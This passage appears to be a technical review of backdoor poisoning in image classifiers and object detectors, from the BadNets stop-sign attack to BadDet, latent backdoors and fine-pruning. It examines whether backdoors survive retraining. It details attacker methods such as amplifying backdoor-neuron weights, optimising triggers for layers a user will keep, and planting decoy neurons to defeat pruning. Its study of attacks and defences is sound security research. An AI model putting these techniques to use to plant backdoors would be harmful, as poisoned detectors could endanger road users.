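| mAP on triggered images, scored against the true labels | 29.1 | 5.3 | 34.4 | 9.8 |
| Attack success rate, % | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |

On VOC with Faster R-CNN, the success rate comes close to the 90% of the stop-sign experiment, on a task with many more classes. The rates on COCO are lower partly because, as Chan and colleagues explain, it contains many small objects that the detector can't find even with the trigger's help, and each counts against the attack. *BadDet+* later reran the label-changing attack on COCO with three detectors and reports success rates of about 99%, though it may count successes differently.

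The middle row of the table is harder to reconcile with the others. If 88.2% of the VOC objects had simply switched from their true label to "person", the detector would have labeled only about 12% correctly, and a score of 29.1 would be surprisingly high. The attack may have worked much less well on rarer classes, which count as much as common ones in a mean over classes. Or the detector may often have drawn two boxes, one labeled "person" and a lower-confidence one with the true label. A second box would matter for a stop sign, since a car's software might still act on it. Gu and colleagues don't say whether their detector ever drew both boxes.

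Several variations suggest that the choice of trigger hardly matters. Placing the chessboard at random inside the box instead of in the corner gave a success rate of 88.3% on VOC with Faster R-CNN, almost the same as before. Pictures of a Pokéball, the sun and a watermelon worked about as well as the chessboard, which is consistent with the 2017 results for the bomb and the flower. A chessboard only 5 pixels square still worked fairly well. The success rate was still 85.2% when the target was "sheep", a much rarer class, instead of "person".

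The experiment differs from the stop-sign attack in ways that could make the backdoor either easier or harder to learn. The chessboard stays the same size whatever object it is placed on, so it covers about half of an object 40 pixels square but less than 1% of one 300 pixels square. The 2017 stickers always took up roughly the same small share of the sign. The attack also makes the detector label every kind of object as a person, so the detector can learn a simple rule that a chessboard means a person, regardless of the object underneath. But that rule has to override dozens of different appearances instead of one red octagon.

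The 30% poisoning rate is also high for an attacker who can only publish data. VOC2007 has about 5,000 training images, so the attacker would have to tamper with about 1,500, and a victim who looked through a few dozen would find dogs labelled as people. Chan and colleagues found that the poisoning rate strongly affects the attack's success.

COCO's 80 classes include stop signs, so the poisoned COCO detectors also learned to label stop signs as people, but *BadDet* gives no separate figure for them. *Poisoning using the BadDet Attacks in ART*, a public tutorial, now offers ready-made versions of all four attacks for Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Its label-changing attack lets the user pick one class to attack and one false label, as in the 2017 attack. The tutorial makes it easier to repeat the experiment, but it poisons only two photographs and reports no success rates, so it is not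 a reproduction.

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues use only digital triggers, in both training and testing. They write that their attacks can carry over to the physical world, but they don't test this. The closest later match to the stop-sign attack is by Doan and colleagues, who show detectors labelling real stop signs as 110 km/h signs when a trigger is present.

### What fine-tuning did to the BadDet backdoors

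Chan and colleagues also tested whether their backdoors would survive retraining. They took detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and fine-tuned them on clean VOC images, as a developer might after downloading a detector trained on a large dataset. The table shows attack success rates in percent on COCO before fine-tuning and on VOC afterward.

| Effect of the trigger | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
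|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the label of its own object | 62.8 | 18.1 | 59.4 | 17.6 |
| Changes the labels of all objects in the image | 47.4 | 13.9 | 48.5 | 14.5 |
| Makes a person disappear | 80.0 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 50.9 |
| Creates a person where there is none | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.1 |

According to the abstract of *BadDet*, fine-tuning on another clean dataset cannot remove the backdoor. The last two rows support this claim, but fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in the label-changing attack, which resembles the stop-sign case. The comparison even understates how much was removed, because VOC is the easier dataset for the attacker, and a detector poisoned directly on VOC reached 88.2%.

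The conditions favored the attacker. Both collections have a "person" class, so the attacker's target label still existed after fine-tuning, which is not always the case in transfer learning.

Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between VOC and COCO classes that share a name. In VOC, "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops, while in COCO it means only televisions. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5% of VOC's "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of its cars. They argue that the trigger can't change a label by itself if the detector has learned new features for the object underneath. This explanation fits both classes, but two is a small sample, and Chan and colleagues don't test it against the simpler explanation that further training overwrote part of the backdoor. If they are right, a label-changing backdoor should survive best when the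 old and new tasks contain nearly identical objects.

The trigger probably also made the detectors miss or mislabel many objects that they didn't call people. The fine-tuned Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 72.5 on clean VOC images, but only 41.8 when the objects carried triggers and the output was scored against the true labels. If the trigger had only turned 18% of objects into people, a score of about 59 would be more likely. YOLOv3 showed a similar drop, from 80.1 to 46.1.

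That would fit the weaker goal that Gu and colleagues set for transfer learning, where any wrong answer counts as success. But a half-transparent chessboard may also hide part of a small object, and *BadDet* doesn't report how a detector trained on clean data performs on the same triggers in this test. It reports that control only for the disappearance attack without fine-tuning, and fewer than 5% of objects vanished in that control.

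### No known repeat of the Swedish experiment

The fine-tuning test in *BadDet* addresses the same broad question as the Swedish experiment but does not replicate it. It uses everyday objects instead of signs and continues training an existing detector, whereas Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers frozen and trained new fully connected layers from scratch. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) also examines whether triggers persist through retraining, but in classifiers rather than detectors.

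No independent reproduction of the transfer from American to Swedish signs is known, although an unpublished or obscure one may exist. Gu and colleagues released their backdoored American detectors, so another group would mainly have to obtain the Swedish images, enlarge the last layer from three classes to five, and retrain the fully connected layers.

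## What survived retraining on Swedish signs?

A backdoor can survive transfer learning only if enough of it is in the layers the developer keeps. Before retraining their American sign detector on Swedish signs, Gu and colleagues searched it for neurons that respond to the sticker.

### Neurons that respond to the sticker

The backdoor was easy to find in the network for handwritten digits. The network's first layer has only 16 filters, each 5 pixels square, and plotting a filter's weights as an image shows what it responds to. In the networks backdoored with a single bright pixel and with a small pattern of pixels, some filters were clearly dedicated to detecting the trigger. The trigger always appears at the same size in the bottom right corner, which is otherwise always dark, so one filter can match it almost exactly.

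The sign detector had no such filters. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs, and therefore the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. They suggest that the network may build up its response to the sticker over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour. Size is a convincing explanation, since a sticker 6 pixels wide in one frame and 12 in another won't match a single small filter. Angle is a weaker one, because the pasted squares always faced the camera. The detector also had to recognise yellow warning signs, so its early layers probably had filters for yellow anyway, and the poisoned images didn't require new ones.

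Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, separately over plain images and images with stickers, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons stood out. They reported that these backdoor neurons are active if and only if the sticker is present, and that the sticker doesn't affect any other neurons in the layer.

The second half of that description is too strong. In the workshop version, Gu and colleagues write only that the other neurons are "largely unaffected". The colour scale on their plot of the differences runs from about −20 to 40, which suggests that some neurons became less active when the sticker was there. This is to be expected, since a sticker also hides part of the sign.

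### What average activations can prove

The averages show that certain neurons tend to be active when a sticker is present. They can't show that these neurons are active on every stickered image and no plain ones, which is what "if and only if" means. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 40 on one plain image in 100, perhaps because of a yellow poster behind the sign, and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.4, which looks like zero on a scale that goes up to 50. An average of 40 on stickered images could mean 40 on all of them, or 80 on half of them and zero on the other half.

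Averages also can't show that these neurons cause the wrong label. A network may carry information at some point without using it there, as *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out about language models. Researchers now usually test for causation by intervening on the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, first identifies features inside a language model that are associated with a trigger. It then sets those features to zero to test whether the backdoor stops working, and adds them to prompts without the trigger to test whether the backdoor behaviour appears.

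In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran a test close to the first of these on the sign detector. They rebuilt the random-target backdoor by adding a stickered, falsely labelled copy of each of the 6,889 training images, so half of the enlarged set was poisoned. They then ran the detector on clean images, ranked the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation, and removed them one by one, starting with the least active.

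At first nothing changed, because the quietest neurons respond to neither plain nor stickered signs. The backdoor then weakened sharply while accuracy on plain signs stayed close to its original level. (Across the sign detector and two other backdoored networks, for faces and speech, this happened after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons.) They stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, and by then the success rate of the sign attack had gone from 98% to 35%. For this attack they define success as

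$$1 - \frac{A_{backdoor}}{A_{clean}}$$

where the two terms are accuracy on stickered and on plain signs. A rate of 35% therefore means that the detector was still about a third less accurate on stickered signs.

So neurons that are quiet on plain signs cause most of the backdoor's effect, at least in this rebuilt detector. The rest probably comes from neurons that plain signs also activate. Liu and colleagues trained other backdoored networks in which plain and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, so a backdoor doesn't need neurons of its own.

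### Replacing the last three layers

In the transfer experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American detector and turns it into a Swedish one. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged, widens the output layer from three sign classes to five, and trains all three fully connected layers from scratch on Swedish signs without stickers. Gu and colleagues chose this method because it is common, takes little compute, and is recommended in several popular tutorials.

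The training images came from a public collection. According to Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset* (2011), a dashboard camera recorded more than 20,000 frames along over 350 km of Swedish roads, and people labelled every fifth frame, for a total of 3,488 signs. A motorway speed sign is typically about 90 cm wide and appears about 50 pixels wide from 30 metres away, so a real Post-it on it would be about 4 pixels wide.

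The university lists seven types of sign, including pedestrian crossings, give-way signs and two speed limits. Gu and colleagues report results for five broad classes (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other) and don't explain how they grouped the signs.

The user replaces the fully connected layers, which hold more than nine-tenths of the detector's weights. But the backdoor neurons are in the frozen layers, which compute the same numbers for a given picture before and after retraining. The neurons were therefore certain to survive. It was less certain that a sticker on a Swedish sign would activate them, because Swedish signs look different from American ones. Gu and colleagues showed that it does when they reported that the backdoor neurons also fire in the Swedish network.

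The sticker seems to activate the neurons less strongly on Swedish signs than on American ones. The colour scale for the difference between stickered and plain images goes up to about 40 for the American signs but only to about 15 for the Swedish ones. The weights were frozen, so the difference must come from the images. For instance, the stickers may be smaller in the Swedish frames, or the neurons may respond partly to the American sign underneath.

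The link from the backdoor neurons to a wrong label is in the fully connected layers, and the user throws it away. What replaces it follows from how training works. Take a backdoor neuron with activation $a_j$ and the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects it to neuron $i$ in the first new layer. A basic training step changes that weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, \delta_i\, a_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_i$ measures how much the loss would change with the input to neuron $i$. If $a_j$ is zero on every plain sign, the change is zero every time, and the weight keeps the random value it started with. (Many training programs also shrink all weights a little at each step, which would slowly weaken it.)

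When the input then contains a stickered sign, $a_j$ might jump to 15, which adds $15\,w_{ij}$ to the input of each neuron $i$ in the next layer. These amounts are essentially random, so they disturb the result without pushing it towards a label the attacker chose. If this explanation is right, a user who also retrains the convolutional layers could weaken the backdoor neurons themselves. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a BadNets backdoor in a classifier of German signs gradually disappeared during fine-tuning on Belgian ones.

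### The result on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues call the retrained network the Swedish BadNet. As a control, they built a second Swedish network in the same way from an American detector trained without the backdoor. They tested both networks on Swedish signs with and without the trigger, and the table gives the percentage of signs each network labelled correctly.

| Swedish test images | Plain, honest network | Plain, backdoored network | With sticker, honest network | With sticker, backdoored network |
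|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 62.4 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 40.9 |
| Other | 59.3 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 44.2 |
| Average | 72.7 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 61.6 |

The sticker lowered the Swedish BadNet's accuracy by 13.3 points, from 74.9% to 61.6%. It lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13 points. Comparing the two networks directly on the same stickered signs gives a slightly smaller difference of 8.6 points.

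On plain signs, the Swedish BadNet was 2.2 points more accurate than the honest network, so a user who checked its accuracy would have no reason to reject it. But both networks got about a quarter of plain signs wrong, while the American detectors got about a tenth wrong. If the user froze all the convolutional layers, as Gu and colleagues describe, the region-proposal network was frozen too, so the Swedish detector still located signs using weights learned from American ones. That may partly explain the higher error rate.

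The drop in accuracy varies widely between classes. Warning signs show the biggest drop in the Swedish BadNet, 22.6 points, but the sticker also lowered the honest network's accuracy on them by 17.3 points, so the backdoor adds only about 5 points. Swedish warning signs are yellow triangles with a red border. A yellow square near the bottom may interrupt the border, which is one of the sign's clearest features, and this could cause even an honest network to misclassify the sign.

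Mandatory signs show a drop of almost the same size, 22.3 points, while the honest network lost only 4.8. The backdoor effect is weaker than this difference suggests, because most of the difference comes from the Swedish BadNet's unusually high accuracy on plain mandatory signs, 69.0% compared with 55.3% for the honest network. On stickered mandatory signs, the two networks are less than 4 points apart.

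The evidence is clearer for information signs and for the "other" class. The two networks had similar accuracy on these signs without a sticker, but with one, the backdoored network was 9.5 points less accurate than the clean network on information signs and 12.7 points less accurate on the "other" class. Both networks were most accurate on prohibitory signs, with or without a sticker, but the backdoored network was still 7.9 points less accurate than the clean one when those signs had stickers.

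The printed averages again aren't plain means of the classes. With plain means, the honest network would fall from 68.4% to 63.1% and the backdoored one from 70.7% to 54.3%. The backdoor would still account for about 11 points of the backdoored network's drop, so the weighting hardly affects the main comparison.

A bigger worry is how much two networks can differ by chance. The 13.7-point gap on plain mandatory signs is larger than the backdoor's whole effect on average accuracy, and there is no obvious reason why a yellow-square backdoor should improve recognition of mandatory signs. Gu and colleagues trained only one honest and one backdoored network for this comparison, and they don't give the number of test signs. On this table alone, an effect of 9 to 11 points is likely but not certain. The strengthened versions described below make it much more convincing.

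### A loss of accuracy without a chosen label

The surviving backdoor is much weaker than the original. In the American random-target experiment, a yellow square cut the detector's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. The Swedish network still labelled more than 60% of signs correctly when the square was present.

The result meets Gu and colleagues' own definition of success for transfer learning, which is high accuracy on plain signs and low accuracy on stickered ones. But nobody has shown the stop-sign attack itself, in which the Swedish network would mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. This experiment couldn't have shown it, because the network has no separate class for either sign, and stop signs aren't among the types that Linköping University lists. Gu and colleagues report only whether each label was right or wrong, not which wrong labels the network gave or how often it failed to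 find the sign at all.

The network retrained on Swedish signs probably started with the random-target backdoor rather than the one that changes "stop" to "speed limit". In the preprint and the journal version, Gu and colleagues label the plot of backdoor neurons as coming from the random-target network, and they treat those neurons as the ones that carried over to the Swedish network. The workshop version suggests the stop-sign backdoor instead, because it is the only sign backdoor they describe there. They made it by pasting a yellow square on every stop sign in the training set. They don't explicitly state which network they transferred in any of the three versions, but the labelled plots are more specific evidence.

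Which network was transferred could matter a good deal. The random-target network was trained with stickers on all three classes of American sign, which would have favored neurons that respond to a sticker on any background. The targeted network only had to detect a yellow square on a red octagon, so its neurons might have responded to that combination but not to a yellow square on a blue Swedish sign. If the random-target network was the one transferred, the experiment doesn't show whether the better-known stop-sign backdoor would do any harm after retraining.

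### Making the backdoor neurons louder

An attacker can increase the disturbance by making the backdoor neurons more active. To do this, the attacker multiplies those neurons' input weights by a factor $k$ before publishing the American detector. Gu and colleagues call this backdoor strengthening. The user then downloads the altered detector and retrains it on Swedish signs as before. Gu and colleagues tried values of $k$ up to 100, retraining separately for each.

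The versions of the paper differ on one detail. In the preprint, Gu and colleagues multiply only the weights, while in the journal version Gu and colleagues multiply the weights and the added constants (the biases). For a neuron that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, as in this layer, multiplying both simply scales the output:

$$\phi(k(wa + b)) = k\,\phi(wa + b)$$

If a neuron's weights and bias are both multiplied by $k$, a silent neuron stays silent, but multiplying only the weights can activate it. Suppose the weighted inputs add up to 2 and the bias is −5. The total is −3, so the neuron is silent. With $k = 10$ and an unchanged bias, the total becomes $20 - 5 = 15$, and the neuron is active on a sign without a sticker. The results in the two versions are identical, so one of the descriptions is probably just imprecise.

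The first three columns below come from Gu and colleagues, and the last two are calculated by subtraction. The last column compares the Swedish BadNet's score on stickered signs with the honest network's score of 70.2%.

| $k$ | Plain signs, % correct | Stickered signs, % correct | Drop caused by sticker, points | Below honest network on stickered signs, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
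| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 39.4 |

Accuracy on stickered signs falls at every step. This is good evidence that the backdoor neurons cause the errors, and better evidence than the averages, because Gu and colleagues changed the neurons and watched the result. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the effect at $k = 1$, since seven separately retrained networks all did much worse on stickered signs and the drop more than doubled as the neurons became stronger. However, they didn't run a control that strengthened an equal number of ordinary neurons, so we don't know whether that would make a network sensitive to stickers too.

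Most of the gain comes early. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 widens the drop by more than 8 points. From $k = 50$ onwards, the drop stays at about 28 points while accuracy on plain signs keeps falling, so an attacker gains nothing by going beyond 50.

The sticker's effect should have some ceiling if it adds a random disturbance, because once the disturbance is large enough to decide the label, making it larger changes little. It is harder to tell whether the backdoor reached that point. At $k = 100$, the network still classified 30.8% of stickered signs correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. But a network that gave every stickered sign the same label would have an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test signs, which could well be 30%.

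By the measure Liu and colleagues use for the American random-target backdoor, strengthening raises the success rate from 18% at $k = 1$ to 48% at $k = 100$. The same measure gives 98% for the original American network in the BadNets paper, so strengthening recovers some of what the retraining destroyed, but far from all of it.

Accuracy on plain signs fell by 15.5 points between $k = 1$ and $k = 100$, so at least some of the strengthened neurons are probably a little active on plain Swedish signs. If they were all inactive without a sticker, and strengthening them only scaled their output, accuracy on plain signs would not have changed. A neuron with an average activation of 0.4, which is practically invisible on the plots, averages 40 when $k$ is 100.

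The yellow backgrounds of many Swedish signs are one possible cause. American warning signs are also yellow, but training had left the neurons mostly inactive for those. Their training had not included yellow surrounded by a red border.

Strengthening the backdoor neurons could also make the American detector less accurate before anyone retrains it, and developers might then not download it. Those neurons may activate too little on American signs without stickers for this to matter. Gu and colleagues show that strengthening works on the retrained Swedish detector, but they don't report any strengthened network's accuracy on American signs, so we don't know whether developers would still want the American one.

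### Where the 25% comes from

The abstracts of all three versions state that the backdoor causes an average drop in accuracy of 25% after retraining. That figure includes the effect of strengthening. On the ordinary Swedish BadNet, the sticker lowers accuracy by 13.3 points. Readers are likely to miss this difference, especially in the introduction to the journal version, where Gu and colleagues give the 25% figure first and then say that strengthening increases the effect further.

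In the body of the preprint, Gu and colleagues give the 25% figure for $k = 20$, as the drop on stickered signs, along with a 3% drop on plain ones. (In the journal version, "25%" becomes "more than 25%".) In the table, accuracy at $k = 20$ is 68.3% on plain signs and 45.1% on stickered ones, a difference of 23.2 points. Getting 25 points requires comparing the 45.1% with the honest network's 70.2% on stickered signs, a difference of 25.1 points. That comparison is reasonable, but it counts some general loss of accuracy as part of the backdoor's effect, because at $k = 20$ the strengthened network is also worse on plain signs.

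The 25% figure doesn't match the relative drop in accuracy either. The sticker reduces the strengthened network's accuracy by 34% at $k = 20$ and the ordinary Swedish BadNet's by 18%.

The 3% drop in accuracy on plain signs doesn't match either. Strengthening lowered that accuracy by 6.6 points compared with the same network at $k = 1$, and left it 4.4 points below the honest network. Accuracy does fall by 3 points between $k = 10$ and $k = 20$, but both of those networks are strengthened.

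The sentence may have been meant to describe $k = 10$, though this is a guess. At $k = 10$, accuracy is 3.6 points lower on plain signs and 25.2 points lower on stickered ones than the 74.9% that the unstrengthened network scored on plain signs, which fits both halves of the claim fairly well. Gu and colleagues also call $k = 10$ the most effective value in the workshop version, where they report a drop of 23.7%, from the honest network's 72.7% on plain signs to "less than 49%" on stickered ones, although the later table has 49.7%.

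For an attacker, $k = 10$ does look like the better choice. The network is just 1.4 points less accurate than the honest one on plain signs, and the sticker lowers its accuracy by 21.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the honest network. Doubling $k$ to 20 adds only 1.6 points to the sticker's effect and lowers accuracy on plain signs, which the user can check, by another 3 points.

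## Does the backdoor survive when more of the network is retrained?

In the Swedish experiment, the user froze every convolutional layer, so the backdoor neurons could not change. Developers often retrain more of the network. In 2019, a group at the University of Chicago argued that even ordinary transfer learning is enough to break a backdoor of the 2017 type.

### The objection

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, treat an ordinary backdoor as a rule that links a trigger to one of the network's output labels. They expect transfer learning to disrupt this rule completely because it discards those labels. The attacker also can't target the student's label from the start, because the teacher doesn't have it. For instance, a classifier of German signs has no class for an American stop sign. By this reasoning, the attacker can only succeed in the short time between the customer's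 retraining and the network going into use.

Gu and colleagues found that a yellow square still lowered their retrained Swedish network's accuracy by 13 points, but they counted any wrong label as a success. Yao and colleagues are interested in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Their objection therefore holds for the rule "yellow note means speed limit", but it is too strong if it means that the sticker becomes harmless.

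### Aiming at a class that doesn't exist yet

Yao and colleagues then designed a "latent backdoor" that overcomes their own objection. The attacker ties the trigger to the features that the target class produces in layers the student will probably keep, rather than to an output label.

Suppose the attacker expects American developers to download a German sign classifier and add a class for American stop signs. The attacker collects a few pictures of those stop signs, gives the teacher a temporary output layer that includes them, and retrains it. Next, the attacker picks a layer $K_t$ and computes a trigger pattern $\Delta$ that makes other signs look like stop signs at that layer:

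$$\Delta^{opt} = \arg\min_{\Delta} \sum_{x}\sum_{x_t} D\Big(F^{K_t}\big(A(x,m,\Delta)\big),\, F^{K_t}(x_t)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is a picture of a stop sign, $x$ is any picture from the attacker's training data, and $A$ pastes the pattern into $x$ at a fixed place $m$. The function $F^{K_t}$ gives the activations at layer $K_t$, and $D$ is the mean squared difference between two sets of activations.

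So far the weights haven't changed. The attacker now adjusts them to bring the triggered pictures even closer to $\phi$, the typical activations for a stop sign, while still training the network to label clean pictures correctly:

$$J = \ell\big(y, F(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\Big(F^{K_t}\big(A(x,m,\Delta^{opt})\big),\, \phi\Big)$$

Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which removes the stop-sign class, and publishes the teacher with advice to freeze at least the first $K_t$ layers. Such advice is normal; Yao and colleagues mention tutorials from Google and Facebook that suggest retraining only the last layer.

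The student's developer unknowingly completes the attack by training the new layers to label real stop signs "stop", because those layers receive almost the same input from a triggered sign. In the Swedish network, there was no reason for the errors to concentrate on any particular label.

To make the backdoor survive more retraining, the attacker gives up the free choice of sticker. When Yao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns instead of a computed one, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. A plain yellow note isn't a computed pattern either, so it would probably do badly too.

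### From German signs to American ones

The traffic-sign test used a small classifier with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Yao and colleagues trained the teacher on about 39,000 cropped German signs of 43 types. They picked the target class at random from the American LISA collection and gave the attacker 50 pictures of it. For the student, they kept the teacher's six convolutional layers and retrained the two fully connected layers on about 3,650 American signs of 17 types.

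They then pasted the trigger, a square covering 4% of the picture, into the bottom right corner of 340 German signs. The student gave all of them the target label. It was 85.6% accurate on clean American signs, compared with 84.7% for a student built from a clean teacher, so a developer would have seen nothing wrong. With only one picture of the target class instead of 50, the attack succeeded 70.1% of the time on average.

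In a more realistic version, the target was the American stop sign and the attacker had no access to the student's data source. Yao and colleagues photographed stop signs in the street with a phone (they report 10 photographs in one place and 16 in another). The attack again succeeded 100% of the time, but 67.1% on average with a single photograph. Software still pasted the trigger into the test images, so only the pictures of the target came from the street.

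These classifiers work on cropped pictures, and a square in the corner of a crop may not touch the sign. The error also runs in the opposite direction from 2017. This backdoor makes the classifier read other signs as stop signs, so a car might brake sharply for a speed-limit sign, while the 2017 backdoor might make it drive through a junction. An attacker could presumably make a speed-limit sign the target and put the trigger on stop signs, since the attack succeeded with a randomly chosen class, but Yao and colleagues report no such test.

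### Retraining the layer that carries the trigger

The latent backdoor depends on certain layers staying unchanged when the student model is trained. Yao and colleagues tested this by varying how many layers of a 16-layer face-recognition network were retrained. The attacker had tied the trigger to layer 14, and attack success fell to 0% when fine-tuning included any earlier layer.

This is a much sharper result than a gradual loss, plausibly because the attack needs a close match at layer 14 between a face with the trigger and the target person's face. That match depends on the exact weights in all the layers up to that point, and training on clean faces changes those weights without doing anything to preserve the match.

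Yao and colleagues ran this test only on faces. In the sign classifier, the trigger sat in the sixth layer, the last convolutional one, so retraining the convolutional layers would probably have removed it too. Using an earlier layer might avoid this, but the attack's success rate dropped a lot when Yao and colleagues tried it. Early layers produce far more numbers (about 25,000 in the face network), so the match is harder to achieve. They think an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

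The developer doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so the safe course is to retrain all of them, but that takes a lot of data. The student in the face test was trained on about 6,000 pictures of 65 people, and its accuracy on clean faces fell as more layers were retrained, because a large network can overfit a small dataset. Developers usually download a trained network because they don't have enough data to train their own, so those most likely to use a poisoned teacher are also likely to lack the data for this defence.

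The attack reduced accuracy here as well. The face student built from the poisoned teacher identified 91.8% of clean faces correctly, compared with 97.4% for one built from a clean teacher. Yao and colleagues call the two comparable, but a 5.6-point gap could make a developer choose a different teacher.

### Fine-tuning and pruning the American detector

A user may also retrain a detector on the same task to remove a backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues tested this on their rebuilt version of the random-target sign backdoor. The backdoored detector started with 85% accuracy on clean signs and an attack success rate of 99.2% (99.1% in their results table). This rate is again the share of its accuracy that the detector loses when the sticker is present.

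"Fine-Pruning" compares fine-tuning on clean images with fine-pruning, in which the user first removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

| Backdoor and defence | Clean signs, % correct | Attack success, % | Stickered signs, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 84.9 | 99.1 | 0.8 |
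| Ordinary, fine-tuning | 85.7 | 92.1 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary, fine-pruning | 87.3 | 28.8 | 62.2 |
| Pruning-aware, no defence | 82.0 | 89.9 | 8.3 |
| Pruning-aware, fine-tuning | 87.2 | 41.9 | 50.7 |
| Pruning-aware, fine-pruning | 87.4 | 36.6 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning alone barely weakened the ordinary backdoor. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor neurons being inactive on clean signs, so training doesn't change their weights. Pruning first removes the inactive neurons, and fine-tuning then restores any accuracy lost on clean signs. That accuracy ended up slightly higher than before.

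This explanation fits their other two networks less well. Fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of a speech backdoor from 77% to 43.5%, and that of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%, even though the face-recognition network also had clearly visible backdoor neurons. Either those neurons weren't completely inactive, or the layers above them changed enough to cancel their effect. Liu and colleagues point out that the sign attack is the hardest of the three to stop, because any wrong label counts as a success.

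Some of the 28.8% success rate that remains after fine-pruning probably has nothing to do with the backdoor. In the 2017 control test, a yellow square lowered the accuracy of a detector with no backdoor by 8 points. By the measure used here, that is a success rate of about 9%, nearly a third of the 28.8%.

This backdoor remained at 92% after fine-tuning, while the Swedish one scored only 18% before strengthening, even though the Swedish user had retrained fewer layers. This is because fine-tuning started from the attacker's output layers, and little in that training would change how they respond to the sticker. In this case, the number of layers retrained therefore matters less than whether the user replaces the old output layers.

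Liu and colleagues also built a backdoor to resist pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its least active neurons, and trains the rest on poisoned data, so that the network has to use the same neurons for ordinary signs and stickers. The attacker then restores the removed neurons as decoys, with lower biases to keep them inactive. A user who prunes the least active neurons removes only these decoys. In the sign detector, further pruning reduced accuracy on clean images while the attack kept working.

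But fine-tuning can change the neurons that clean signs activate, and fine-tuning alone reduced this backdoor's success rate from 89.9% to 41.9%. The attacker has to choose between evading fine-tuning and evading pruning, so a user who does both gets a fairly good result either way. Liu and colleagues don't promise that this will last, because fine-tuning begins from weights that the attacker chose. They could not rule out weights from which training on clean data would settle on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

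Fine-pruning worked poorly against the latent backdoor. When Yao and colleagues pruned their face network, attack success began to fall only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons, and clean accuracy eventually dropped below 11.5%. This would make sense if the trigger produces the same features as a real person's face, since pruning couldn't then remove the network's response to the trigger without also removing its response to the face.

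### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a backdoor with a physical trigger survives retraining in a detector. The trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. The researchers trained detectors on photographs with bounding boxes around everyone except the person in that shirt, so the detectors learned to miss its wearer.

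Ma and colleagues tested retraining on CenterNet, a detector that predicts objects in a single pass. The backdoored version recognised 20 kinds of object, and they imagined a user who wanted to add elephants and stop signs. They first trained the model for 50 rounds with all the reusable layers frozen, then for another 50 with every layer free to change. None of the new training images contained the trigger.

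Across 16 phone videos, the wearer went undetected in an average of 98.95% of frames before retraining and 78.54% afterwards. In the four videos filmed within two metres, the attack still worked in every frame. In the other 12, where people were up to ten metres away, its average success rate fell from about 99% to 71%, with a low of 53% in one video. After retraining, the backdoor seems to have needed a clearer view of the shirt to work. A car has to recognise a stop sign from much further away than two metres, so a weakened stop-sign backdoor might fail at that range.

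The conditions also helped the backdoor survive. The user kept all 20 old classes, including "person", and roughly 14,000 of the about 20,000 retraining images came from the collection the detector had already seen. A detector moving from American to Swedish signs would change much more. The attack also makes an object vanish instead of changing its label, and in the fine-tuning test by Chan and colleagues in *BadDet*, vanishing attacks lasted much better than label-changing ones. Ma and colleagues expect more rounds of training to weaken the T-shirt backdoor further.

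### Cleaning a sign detector with 100 photographs

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, put backdoors into three modern traffic-sign detectors, two convolutional and one transformer-based, using a large public collection of street photographs with labelled signs. A patch on any sign made the detector either give the sign the attacker's label or miss it. The user had about 100 clean photographs, 5% of the training data, and didn't know the trigger.

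They tried ordinary fine-tuning, pruning, the two together (fine-pruning) and a refined form of fine-tuning. The best of these left a median attack success rate of 65.3%. This result on newer detectors agrees with the 2018 result for fine-tuning alone, but it is less encouraging about fine-pruning. The user may have had too few clean photographs to change the network much.

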